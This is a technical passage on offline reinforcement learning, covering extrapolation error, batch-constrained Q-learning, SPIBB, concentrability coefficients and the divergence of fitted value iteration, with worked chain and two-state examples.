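The dataset size at the peak grows with the length of the chain, because each extra step halves the share of episodes that finish. A chain of twenty steps would reach the same 16% peak at about two million episodes. Real datasets may be in this range, judging by a rough comparison with the 19,275 sepsis patients described earlier. If a policy always chose an action that doctors choose half the time, about two of these patients would have received its whole sequence of treatments over 13 steps, the average length of a record. Value iteration can use more than those two histories, because it combines parts of histories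 that pass through the same states, but its estimates for late states may still come from very few patients.

A chance overestimate is also more likely in a larger problem. If twenty separate chains led from the start, each covered as well as the single chain is in a dataset of 1,000 episodes, at least one would look better than leaving in about 95% of datasets.

Missing data no longer protects the algorithm if the initial values are high. If every entry starts at 1, the algorithm would wrongly advance in almost every dataset of 100 episodes and in about 75% of datasets of 1,000. With 10,000 episodes, nearly every pair has a record, and the figure is again about 7%. Starting at 0 is thus a form of pessimism in this example, but it applies to a pair only until the pair has its first record.

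### The decision process implied by the counts

The decision process that Fujimoto and colleagues built from the transition counts shows what the algorithm has computed. Call this process $M_{\mathcal{B}}$ and the true one $M$, and let $N(s,a,s')$ be the number of times that the batch $\mathcal{B}$ contains a transition from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$. For recorded pairs, the transition probabilities of $M_{\mathcal{B}}$ are the observed frequencies:

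$$p_{\mathcal{B}}(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{N(s,a,s')}{\sum_{\tilde s} N(s,a,\tilde s)}$$

Theorem 1 in their paper states that Q-learning on the batch solves $M_{\mathcal{B}}$. Drawing transitions uniformly from the batch produces the next states of each recorded pair with the same frequencies as $M_{\mathcal{B}}$, so learning from the batch is equivalent to learning from unlimited experience in $M_{\mathcal{B}}$. The standard convergence proof for Q-learning then applies there.

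The chain fits this form if success and failure are two different end states. In the dataset with one lucky completion, $p_{\mathcal{B}}$ assigns probability 1 to success after the final step, so advancing is the optimal policy in $M_{\mathcal{B}}$. The algorithm has solved $M_{\mathcal{B}}$ correctly, but the true probability of success after that step is 0.3.

Fujimoto and colleagues also derive how such errors travel. For a policy $\pi$, let $Q^\pi_{\mathcal{B}}$ be its value function in $M_{\mathcal{B}}$, and define the extrapolation error in a table as $\epsilon(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi_{\mathcal{B}}(s,a)$. A negative error means that the estimate is too high. The error satisfies a recursion much like the Bellman equation:

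$$\begin{aligned}\epsilon(s,a) = {}&\sum_{s'}\big(p_M(s' \mid s,a) - p_{\mathcal{B}}(s' \mid s,a)\big)\Big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a' \mid s')\,Q^\pi_{\mathcal{B}}(s',a')\Big)\\ &+ \gamma\sum_{s'}p_M(s' \mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a' \mid s')\,\epsilon(s',a')\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the error arising at the pair itself. It multiplies each mistake in the transition probabilities by the value of the outcome, so a mistake about a valuable outcome matters more. The second line is the error passed back from later states.

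For the policy that always advances, the first line at state 10 is

$$(0.3 - 1)\times 1 + (0.7 - 0)\times 0 = -0.7$$

and the second line is zero because the episode ends. At state 9, the data correctly show that advancing always leads to state 10. The first line is therefore zero, but the second passes on the full −0.7. The same holds at every earlier state, and the error at the start is −0.7, the difference between the true value of 0.3 and the estimate of 1. With a discount factor below 1, it would shrink to $-0.7\gamma^9$, or about −0.44 for $\gamma = 0.95$.

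More records of the early steps can't reduce this error, because the estimated transition probabilities there are already exact. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a policy's values are free of error for every possible reward function only if $p_{\mathcal{B}}$ equals $p_M$ at every pair the policy visits. One record per pair is enough for this in a deterministic process, but a random process may require infinitely many.

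### Thresholds on the probability of an action

Several algorithms restrict which actions can enter the training targets. Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQL), which allows the maximum to use only actions that the batch contains for the next state:

$$r + \gamma\max_{a' \text{ with } (s',a') \in \mathcal{B}} Q(s',a')$$

This removes the influence of initial values for unrecorded actions. In the chain with every entry initially at 1, it would cut the chance of wrongly advancing with 1,000 episodes from about 75% to 14%. The 14% remains because in those cases the batch contains the final step and its lucky reward.

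In a deterministic process, BCQL is guaranteed to find the best policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs, provided that every recorded non-terminal next state also appears in the batch as a state with a recorded action. That policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy from any state in the batch. The chain falls outside this guarantee only because its last step is random. If that step always gave a reward of 0, the algorithm would learn this from one completed episode and choose to leave. Medical decisions generally fall outside the guarantee too, because patients with similar records can respond differently to the same treatment.

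Liu and colleagues added a threshold to BCQL, so that the maximum is taken only over actions whose estimated probability $\hat\mu(a' \mid s')$ under the behaviour policy is high enough. They note that this is closer to the neural-network version of the algorithm. BEAR, which Kumar, Fu and co-authors proposed in 2019, also restricts the targets to actions that the behaviour policy is likely to take. Liu and colleagues say that, when the values are stored in a table, the version of BEAR used in its theoretical analysis is essentially BCQL with a non-zero threshold.

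The threshold applies to the probability of the action given the state, which doesn't depend on how rare the state is. In the chain, the behaviour policy advances from state 10 with probability 1/2, as it does from state 1, so a threshold of 0.1 would almost never exclude either action. If only one episode reaches state 10 and it advances, the estimated probability of advancing there is 1, and the action appears most certain in the rarest state. The probability of completing the chain is the product of the ten probabilities of advancing, which can be tiny even if each one passes the threshold.

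A policy can choose common actions at every step and still reach states that the data hardly cover. Liu and colleagues find the same weakness in the theory behind BEAR. The algorithm doesn't control one term in its error bound, because even when the action probabilities overlap well, the overlap between the state-action distributions can shrink exponentially with the number of steps.

### Falling back on the behaviour policy

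Laroche and co-authors introduced a different rule, SPIBB, in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017). The algorithm starts from a known baseline policy, usually the behaviour policy, and a minimum count $N_\wedge$. If a state-action pair has fewer than $N_\wedge$ records, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the baseline. In each state, SPIBB gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with at least $N_\wedge$ records. It repeats this step until it reaches the best policy the constraint allows, judged by the transition frequencies in the data.

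On the chain, the rule works because it counts joint state-action pairs. With $N_\wedge = 10$ and 1,000 episodes distributed as expected, both actions have about 16 records in state 6 but only about 8 in state 7, so SPIBB copies the baseline in states 7 to 10. A lucky reward of 1 at the end makes state 10 worth 0.5, since the policy advances from it only half the time. States 9, 8 and 7 are then worth 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. The policy is free to advance every time in states 2 to 6, so advancing from the start is also worth 0.0625, which is less than the alternative's 0.5.

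Once both actions in state 10 have ten records, SPIBB can follow the estimates there, and with exactly ten completions it would wrongly advance 4.7% of the time. Raising the threshold $N_\wedge$ reduces this risk but leaves the algorithm fewer opportunities to improve on the baseline.

This calculation used the true behaviour policy, which is often unknown. If SPIBB has to estimate it from counts, the estimate is poor in the same rare states where the algorithm depends on it. For example, if a state occurs only once in the data, the behaviour policy may have taken an action that it normally takes 5% of the time, and the reward may have happened to be 1. With the true policy and a value of 0 for the unrecorded actions, SPIBB values the state at 0.05. The estimated policy always takes the recorded action, so with it SPIBB values the state at 1. The effect of this error on earlier decisions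 depends on how likely the state is and how large its rewards are.

*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds for SPIBB in finite decision processes when the algorithm estimates the baseline from the data, and supports them with experiments on randomly generated problems. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise says that an estimate can replace the assumption of a known baseline.

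A policy can be safe under these bounds without being the best one, because "safe" here means probably not much worse than the baseline. In the chain, the behaviour policy earns only about 0.25. An algorithm that wrongly advances earns 0.3, so it passes a test of safe improvement even though it earns 0.2 less than leaving would and its estimate of the return is far too high.

The guarantees can also be too weak to help in practice. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) checked them for provably safe algorithms of this type on two benchmarks and found that the bounds become useful only with huge amounts of data. The paper also showed that Soft-SPIBB, a variant from *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) that allows small departures from the baseline at uncertain pairs, had been wrongly claimed to be provably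 safe. It introduced corrected versions with valid proofs, but a heuristic version performed best in its experiments.

### Two test problems

Liu and colleagues built two small decision processes to expose these weaknesses. Episodes last two steps in one and ten in the other, and the optimal policy in both is to reach a particular state. For each dataset size, they ran every algorithm 100 times and recorded how often it converged to the optimal policy. The algorithms included approximate value iteration, approximate policy iteration, BCQL with several thresholds, and SPIBB. All methods used tables, and the researchers took the observed frequencies in the data as maximum likelihood estimates of the behaviour probabilities.

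The two-step problem contains a rare transition. Small datasets seldom include it, so it does little harm. As the datasets grow, the transition begins to appear, and the earlier algorithms use unreliable value estimates from it in their targets. Their success rate falls, and recovers only when the datasets are large enough to correct those estimates. SPIBB is among the algorithms that perform poorly, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the estimated behaviour policy being unreliable after rare transitions.

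The ten-step problem is a combination lock, a standard design in which only a long sequence of particular actions reaches the goal. Even when the behaviour policy gives high probability to each action in a sequence, its chance of reaching the states at the end falls exponentially with the sequence's length. BCQL performs badly on this problem because its threshold doesn't exclude those rarely reached states, and tabular BEAR does badly for the same reason. Liu and colleagues say that SPIBB is robust to this type of failure when it is given the behaviour policy.

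Their own two algorithms assign a value of 0 to any state-action pair with fewer than about ten records, and both found the optimal policy in these problems when the data covered it. The researchers designed the problems to make the earlier methods fail, so the results don't show how often such failures occur elsewhere. They do show that the failures can occur without a neural network or a large state space. The comparison with SPIBB also depends on withholding the behaviour policy, which is realistic for hospital records but less so when the data come from a computer program whose action probabilities are available.

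### Convergence to a bad policy

The estimates converge in all of these tabular failures. Each round of value iteration applies the Bellman optimality operator of $M_{\mathcal{B}}$ exactly, which guarantees convergence for $\gamma < 1$. In the chain, the estimates never exceed 1, the largest reward in the data. They stop changing after ten rounds even with $\gamma = 1$, so running the algorithm for longer would return the same policy.

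Jamieson, in lecture slides on statistical reinforcement learning at the University of Washington, describes the cost of planning in an estimated model as uncertainty about two policies, the optimal one and the learned one. A short calculation shows why. Write $J$ for a policy's true expected return and $\hat J$ for its return in the estimated process. The loss of the learned policy $\hat\pi$ compared with the optimal policy $\pi^*$ is

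$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The middle bracket can't be positive, because $\hat\pi$ is optimal in the estimated process. The loss is therefore at most the sum of the other two brackets, which measure how much the estimated process understates the optimal policy's value and overstates the learned policy's value.

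With one lucky completion, the three brackets are 0, −0.5 and 0.7, which add up to the loss of 0.2. The estimated value of the optimal policy is exactly right, with about 500 records of leaving at the start. The entire loss comes from the error in evaluating a policy that almost no episode followed, so more records of leaving wouldn't reduce it.

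## Error bounds and the coverage they require

The loss in the chain came from overstating the learned policy's value. A similar calculation works when regression replaces the table, except that regression produces a fitted function $f$ instead of an estimated decision process. The Bellman error, $f - \mathcal{T}f$, measures how far $f$ is from satisfying the Bellman equation at each state-action pair. It is positive when $f$ is higher than the expected reward plus the expected discounted value that $f$ assigns to the next state.

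### From Bellman error to lost return

Let $J_f(\pi)$ be the return that $f$ predicts for a policy $\pi$, which is the average of $f(s_0,a_0)$ over starting states with $\pi$ choosing $a_0$. Along any trajectory,

$$f(s_0,a_0) - \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[f(s_t,a_t) - r_t - \gamma f(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

because every value of $f$ after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Averaging over the trajectories of $\pi$ turns each bracket into $f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f$ at the pair visited at time $t$. The discounted frequencies of those visits are the occupancy $d^\pi$ divided by $1-\gamma$, so

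$$J_f(\pi) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big[f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f\big]$$

Jiang and Xie call this Bellman error telescoping. It is an exact equality, and errors of opposite sign can cancel.

Now write $\pi_f$ for the greedy policy of $f$ and split its loss into three parts:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_f) = \big[J(\pi^*) - J_f(\pi^*)\big] + \big[J_f(\pi^*) - J_f(\pi_f)\big] + \big[J_f(\pi_f) - J(\pi_f)\big]$$

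The middle bracket can't be positive, since $\pi_f$ takes the action with the highest $f$ in every state. Telescoping applies to the other two. For $\pi^*$ it gives the average of $\mathcal{T}^{\pi^*}f - f$, which is at most the average of $\mathcal{T}f - f$ because $\mathcal{T}$ uses the highest next value. For $\pi_f$ the two operators agree. The result is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_f) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi^*}}\big[\mathcal{T}f - f\big] + \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_f}}\big[f - \mathcal{T}f\big]\Big)$$

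The average under $\pi^*$ measures how much $f$ understates values where the best policy goes. Expecting data there is reasonable, since nobody can learn a good policy from records that contain nothing about it. The average under $\pi_f$ measures how much $f$ overstates values where the learned policy goes. The data need not cover the state-action pairs that $\pi_f$ visits, and choosing actions that maximize $f$ tends to lead $\pi_f$ to pairs where $f$ is too high.

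In the ten-state chain with one lucky completion, $f$ is 1 for advancing in every state and 0.5 for leaving state 1. The Bellman error is zero everywhere except at the final step, where $f$ is 1 and the true expected reward is 0.3. With $\gamma = 1$, we can replace the occupancy with an average over the steps of an episode, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ with the number of steps. The best policy leaves immediately, with no error. The learned policy takes ten steps with an average error of 0.07, so the bound is 0.7. The actual loss is 0.2. The bound is 0.5 higher because it leaves out the middle bracket, which is −0.5.

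### What a change of distribution costs

Regression controls the average squared error over the data distribution $\mu$, whereas the bound needs the average error over a policy's occupancy. Write $\xi = f - \mathcal{T}f$, and let $C_\pi$ be the largest density ratio of $\pi$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\xi^2] = \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\,\xi(s,a)^2 \le C_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\xi^2]$$

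An average is never larger in size than the root of the average square, so

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\xi]\big| \le \sqrt{C_\pi}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu[\xi^2]}$$

Changing from the data distribution to the policy's occupancy therefore costs a factor of $\sqrt{C_\pi}$.

The final step of the chain makes up one in 2,046 transitions under the behaviour policy and one in ten under the learned policy, so its density ratio is about 205, compared with 4 for the best policy. The root mean square Bellman error is 0.0155 on the data distribution and 0.22 on the learned policy's steps. It grows by the full factor of $\sqrt{205}$, or about 14, because all of the error is at the state-action pair with the highest ratio. The root mean square on the learned policy's steps is also three times the average error of 0.07, so using it raises the bound on the loss from 0.7 to 2.2, although no return can exceed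 1.

Jiang and Xie combine these steps with a statistical guarantee for methods that minimise the Bellman error directly. Suppose that $\mathcal{F}$ contains $|\mathcal{F}|$ functions and satisfies Bellman completeness, meaning that the Bellman update of any function in the class is also in the class. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_f) \lesssim \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big(\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}} + \sqrt{C_{\pi_f}}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

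Nobody knows $\pi_f$ before the algorithm runs, so a guarantee made in advance has to replace $C_{\pi_f}$ with the largest coefficient among all policies the algorithm could return. This is why the guarantee requires coverage of every policy.

The density ratio compares visits to state-action pairs, which is much less demanding than comparing whole histories. Jiang and Xie illustrate this with a process with one state and two actions, where the behaviour policy chooses at random. A policy that always takes the same action has $C_\pi = 2$ however long the process runs. Importance sampling, which weights complete histories, uses weights of up to $2^H$ for $H$ steps, or 8,192 for the 13 steps of an average sepsis record.

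### The classical bounds

Fitted Q iteration doesn't minimise the Bellman error. Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a process of two states and one action, where state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and all rewards are zero. If the data contain only transitions from state 1, each round sets the value of state 1 to $\gamma$ times the previous value of state 2, and may then set state 2 to anything. The Bellman error at state 1 can stay large, although the data cover that state completely. (This can happen only because the data lack state 2, which makes the coefficient infinite.)

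The classical analyses instead follow the regression error from round to round. If each round's $f_k$ differs from $\mathcal{T}f_{k-1}$ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every pair, the errors add up to at most

$$\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \dots = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

plus a remainder from the starting function that shrinks as the rounds continue. A greedy policy loses at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest error in its value function, a result that Xie and Jiang credit to Singh and Yee (1994). The loss is therefore at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, or $800\varepsilon$ when $\gamma = 0.95$.

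This argument needs a bound on the error at every state-action pair, including pairs with no records, which regression can't provide. Munos replaced the worst-case error with an average over the data distribution and introduced the concentrability coefficient to account for the difference. His *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration* (2003) covered policy iteration, and *Performance Bounds in $L_p$-Norm for Approximate Value Iteration* (2007) covered value iteration. Szepesvári and Munos (2005) and Munos and Szepesvári (2008) added the sampling error of a finite dataset.

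A simplified version appears in Chen and Jiang (2019), *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*. They call a distribution $\nu$ over state-action pairs admissible if some policy produces it at some time step, where the policy may change from one step to the next. Their assumption is that

$$\frac{\nu(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C \quad\text{for every admissible } \nu \text{ and every pair } (s,a)$$

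Under this assumption and Bellman completeness, fitted Q iteration run for enough rounds loses at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of transitions is of the order of

$$n = \frac{C\,\ln(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}$$

Solving for the loss gives $\sqrt{C/n}$ again, now multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. The guarantee holds even if the estimates oscillate and never settle.

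The definition includes policies that change at every step because fitted Q iteration computes each round's targets with a new greedy policy. The targets for $f_K$ use actions greedy for $f_{K-1}$, whose targets used actions greedy for $f_{K-2}$, and so on. An error from an early round reaches the final estimate through the states that this sequence of policies would visit. The sequence isn't known before training, so the assumption covers all possible sequences.

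These bounds can be too loose to be useful even when coverage is good. For a class of 1,000 functions, with $\delta = 0.05$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, $n$ is about 160 million times $C$, ignoring the theorem's unspecified constant. The sepsis data described earlier contain about 250,000 transitions. Xie and Jiang prove that the sample size for a method that estimates the Bellman error directly grows with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$ rather than the fourth power, so part of the 160 million comes from the algorithm and its analysis rather than the data.

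The coefficient can also be large when the data match the policy exactly. Xie and Jiang consider a long chain of states with only one action, hence only one policy, and let $\mu$ be its occupancy. The density ratio is 1 everywhere. The classical coefficients instead compare $\mu$ with the policy's distribution at each separate time step $t$. The policy is certain to be in state $t$ at that step, but the state has probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ under $\mu$, so the ratio is

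$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\gamma^t}$$

For $\gamma = 0.95$, this is at least 20. If the chain has 59 or more steps before its absorbing end state, the ratio at that state is also above 20, so every weighted average of the per-step ratios is at least 20.

### Two problems with a large coefficient

Liu and colleagues object that a bound over all policies must allow for policies nobody would want to use. Suppose there are 10,000 records of a single decision, 99.9% of them of a good action and 0.1% of a bad one. A policy that always takes the bad action has a density ratio of $1/0.001$, so $C$ for all policies is 1,000 and $n/C$ is ten, the number of records of the bad action. A policy that always takes the good action has a ratio of $1/0.999$, or about 1.001. The factor $\sqrt{C/n}$ in the error bound is therefore 0.32 for all policies together and 0.01 for the good policy alone.

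In the second problem, no dataset has a small coefficient. Suppose each of $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions leads to a different new state, and this continues for $H$ steps, as in a decision tree. The last step has $|\mathcal{A}|^H$ different state-action pairs. Their probabilities under $\mu$ add up to at most 1, so at least one of them has a probability of $|\mathcal{A}|^{-H}$ or less. Some policy is certain to reach that pair at the last step. Therefore

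$$C \ge |\mathcal{A}|^H$$

for any data distribution. Two actions and ten steps give at least 1,024. With 25 dose combinations and 13 steps, the figure would be about $1.5\times10^{18}$ if patients with different treatment histories never reached the same state. And yet one path through the tree can be well covered. If half of the recorded episodes follow the best path, the density ratio of the best policy is at most 2, averaged over the steps of an episode.

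Chen and Jiang prove that, without restrictions on the transition probabilities, no polynomial number of samples can guarantee a near-optimal policy, even under the most favourable data distribution. The tree makes this plausible. If only one of the final pairs gives a reward and the researchers must plan their sampling before they know which one, a dataset much smaller than $|\mathcal{A}|^H$ will probably miss it.

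Assuming a small $C$ therefore restricts the environment as well as the dataset. One suitable environment is a low-rank process, where the probability of each next state is a sum of $d$ products, each multiplying a feature of the current state-action pair by a feature of the next state. For these processes, Jiang and Xie report that some data distribution keeps $C_\pi$ at or below $|\mathcal{A}|d$ for every policy under consideration. With 25 actions and $d = 10$, this bound is 250, regardless of the number of states. But the result only shows that such a distribution exists, and hospital records may be distributed quite differently.

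### Weaker measures of coverage

A modest improvement is to average the density ratio instead of taking its maximum. Xie and Jiang use $\mathbb{E}_\mu[(d^\pi/\mu)^2]$, which is never larger than $C_\pi$. For policy B in the invented patient dataset, which had a maximum ratio of 250, the average measure is

$$0.75\times 2.5 + 0.25\times 250 \approx 64$$

compared with 2.3 for policy A. The average gives less weight to a badly covered pair that the policy seldom visits, but B spends a quarter of its time on one, so its value remains high.

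Single-policy coverage requires much less. It asks only that the data cover one comparison policy $\pi_{\text{cp}}$, which might be the best policy or just a good one. For a suitable pessimistic algorithm, which ranks policies by a lower bound on their value, Jiang and Xie give the guarantee

$$J(\pi_{\text{cp}}) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi_{\text{cp}}}\ln(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

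where $\Pi$ is the set of candidate policies. The coefficient of the learned policy has disappeared. If the algorithm never overstates the value of the policy it returns, the bracket $J_f(\pi_f) - J(\pi_f)$ can't be positive, and the bound no longer has to pay for errors where that policy goes. The guarantee holds for every comparison policy at once, so it remains useful when the best policy is poorly covered but a fairly good one is well covered.

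Ordinary greedy algorithms don't get this guarantee. In the problems that Rashidinejad and colleagues constructed, the greedy choice could lose a lot even though the best policy's density ratio was below 1.1. Liu and colleagues note that some methods that collect their own data have guarantees that depend only on coverage of the optimal policy. These methods are hard to extend to batch learning because it collects no new data that could correct wrong estimates.

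Coverage can also be measured relative to the function class. If every function in $\mathcal{F}$ that is accurate on the data must also be accurate where the policy goes, the policy can visit unrecorded pairs safely. Jiang and Xie define

$$C_\pi^{\text{sq}} = \max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big[(f-\mathcal{T}^\pi f)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(f-\mathcal{T}^\pi f)^2\big]}$$

For a linear class with features $\phi$ that satisfies Bellman completeness, the Bellman errors are also linear. With $\Sigma_\mu$ and $\Sigma_\pi$ for the averages of $\phi\phi^\top$ under the data and under the policy's occupancy, this gives

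$$C_\pi^{\text{sq}} \le \max_u \frac{u^\top\Sigma_\pi u}{u^\top\Sigma_\mu u}$$

The data then need to cover the directions in feature space that the policy uses, but not each pair.

If we only want the policy's average return, positive and negative errors may cancel, so we can take the average in the numerator before squaring. In the linear case, the resulting coefficient satisfies

$$C_\pi^{\text{avg}} \le \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\phi]^\top\,\Sigma_\mu^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\phi]$$

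It requires coverage of a single direction, the policy's mean feature.

The two-drug example from the discussion of linear regression shows how much these measures can differ. Of its 1,000 records, 998 had both doses high or both low, and each mixed combination occurred once. The last two columns are the linear upper bounds:

| Policy | Largest density ratio | Relative to the linear class | Mean feature |
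|---|---|---|---|
| Both doses always high | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Always the same mixed combination | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Each mixed combination half the time | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Both doses always doubled | infinite | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The low figure for the doubled dose, which never occurs in the data, again depends entirely on the linear model being right.

The policy that alternates between mixed combinations has a mean feature of zero. Its two values are $w_1 - w_2$ and $w_2 - w_1$, which sum to zero for any weights, so its average value is known exactly. The same data provide very little information about which of the two combinations is better. A greedy policy would pick the combination with the higher estimate, and its mean-feature coefficient would be 500. Coverage of the mean feature is enough to evaluate a given policy's return. Jiang and Xie point out that accurate values for individual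 pairs require the stronger condition on $C^{\text{sq}}$.

All of these measures except the all-policy bound require a policy's occupancy. When decisions affect later states, an algorithm can only estimate that occupancy, and a large error in predicting which states the policy will visit makes the estimated coverage wrong too.

### Does a large coefficient explain a failure?

Liu and colleagues write that approximate value and policy iteration often diverge in practice, "likely due to the failure of this assumption". The bounds guarantee a small loss when the coefficient is small and their other conditions hold. When the coefficient is large, the upper limit on the loss is too high to be useful, and the actual loss may be anything below it. The bounds therefore don't establish that the failed assumption causes the divergence.

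The two-action problem shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose the common action has a mean reward of 0.6 and the rare one 0.3, with rewards of 0 or 1, and each action appears exactly as often as expected:

| Records | Records of the rare action | $C$ | $\sqrt{C/n}$ | Chance that the greedy choice is the rare action | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.71 | 9% | 0.027 |
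| 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.32 | 3% | 0.009 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.10 | below 0.0001% | almost 0 |

The coefficient $C$ is 1,000 in every row. If the rare action always gave a reward of 0, $C$ would still be 1,000, but the greedy algorithm would never choose that action at any of these dataset sizes.

An infinite coefficient can be harmless too. In a decision tree with deterministic, non-negative rewards, tabular value iteration that starts at 0 finds the best recorded path, so one record of the optimal path is enough even if most of the tree is missing from the data. If the initial values were high, the same algorithm would choose an unrecorded branch wherever it could reach one, with the same data and coefficient.

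These theorems can't identify poor coverage as the cause of divergence, because their assumptions rule divergence out. Chen and Jiang, as well as Liu and colleagues, assume that every function in $\mathcal{F}$ has values between 0 and $V_{\max}$, so estimates can oscillate or be badly wrong but can't grow without bound. The lower bound proved by Chen and Jiang doesn't identify the cause either, because it concerns the worst case over a family of problems and not a particular run of an algorithm.

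Researchers would need to know which state-action pairs the learned policy visits before attributing a particular failure to coverage. The relevant coefficient is $C_{\pi_f}$, since a badly covered pair that the policy avoids has no direct effect on its return. They would also need evidence that the estimates for the pairs it visits are too high. In the chain, the final step would have been just as rare if its one recorded reward had been 0, but the algorithm would then have correctly left at the start.

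The most direct test is to add records of the suspected pairs and train again without changing the algorithm, function class or other data. If coverage is the cause, the overestimate should shrink, and adding the same number of records elsewhere should reduce it much less, as with the early steps of the chain. If the failure persists when the learned policy is well covered and the sample is large, the function class is a likely cause, because the guarantees also assume Bellman completeness. Researchers with a simulator can run all of these checks. With hospital records alone, they can only estimate which states and actions the policy would reach, and the estimate is least reliable for the patients and treatments missing from the records.

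## When approximate value iteration and policy iteration diverge

Liu and colleagues cite two papers on neural-network control, Riedmiller (2005) and Hafner and Riedmiller (2011), as evidence that approximate value and policy iteration often diverge in practice. They suspect that a large concentrability coefficient is the cause, but their own small test problems can't show whether it is, because they use tabular estimates, which converge.

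Other explanations concern the assumptions these methods rely on. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) write in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* that methods such as fitted Q iteration can diverge when the function class doesn't meet the conditions required by the methods' guarantees. Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, trace instability to both the coverage and function-class assumptions.

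Two examples, small enough to work out by hand, show that approximate value iteration and policy iteration can diverge on well-covered data, and that poor coverage does not always make them diverge.

### Divergence on well-covered data

*Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) uses the same two-state process as Xie and Jiang's example above, in which state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 loops back to itself, and both true values are zero. A linear model with a single weight $w$ gives state 1 the value $w$ and state 2 the value $2w$, so it matches the true values exactly when $w = 0$.

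Both states lead to state 2, so in round $k$ every record has the target $2\gamma w_k$. If a share $p$ of the records comes from state 2, least squares gives

$$w_{k+1} = \arg\min_w\Big[(1-p)(w - 2\gamma w_k)^2 + p\,(2w - 2\gamma w_k)^2\Big] = \gamma\,\frac{2+2p}{1+3p}\,w_k$$

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy weighted the two states equally, which makes the multiplier $6\gamma/5$. The estimates then diverge for any $\gamma$ above 5/6 unless $w$ starts at zero. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each round multiplies $w$ by 1.08. If $w$ starts at 1, the estimate for state 1 is about 2,200 after 100 rounds, and the estimate for state 2 is twice that.

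The table shows how the multiplier changes with $p$ when every episode starts in state 1. The last column is the classical coefficient, which compares the data with the distribution at each time step separately.

| Share of data on state 2 | Multiplier per round | Largest density ratio | Classical coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.52 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 1.08 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 3 |
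| 0.90 | 0.92 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 10 | 100 |

The lowest classical coefficient any dataset can have in this process is 2, and the dataset that reaches it makes the estimates diverge. With 99% of the data on state 2, the coefficient is 100 and the estimates converge. They still converge if state 1 is missing altogether, which makes the coefficient infinite, because each round multiplies $w$ by 0.9. The algorithm never uses the value of state 1 in a target, so records of state 1 lower the coefficient without stabilising the estimates. These records pull $w$ up towards a target inflated by the estimated value of state 2.

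At $p = 0.5$, the target for both states is $1.8w$. State 1 currently has the value $w$, so its records raise the weight. State 2 has the value $2w$, so its records lower the weight, but not enough to offset the increase. The fitted values are $1.08w$ for state 1 and $2.16w$ for state 2, so the next targets are higher.

More data wouldn't help, because the calculation already uses the exact transition probabilities and rewards. But small errors can start the growth. If the rewards in state 1 are random and happen to average 0.01 in the data instead of zero, $w$ grows from 0 to about 55 in 100 rounds.

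The maximum over actions can't cause this divergence, because there is only one action. The estimates can also diverge downwards, falling without limit if $w$ starts below zero. Divergence is therefore a different failure from selecting actions whose values happen to be overestimated, although a maximum can contribute to it.

### Realisability and Bellman completeness

The two-state model satisfies realisability, because its function class contains the true values, but it isn't Bellman complete. The Bellman update of $(w, 2w)$ is $(1.8w, 1.8w)$, which gives both states the same value, whereas every function in the class gives state 2 twice the value of state 1. Unless $w$ is zero, the update lies outside the class and regression cannot return it.

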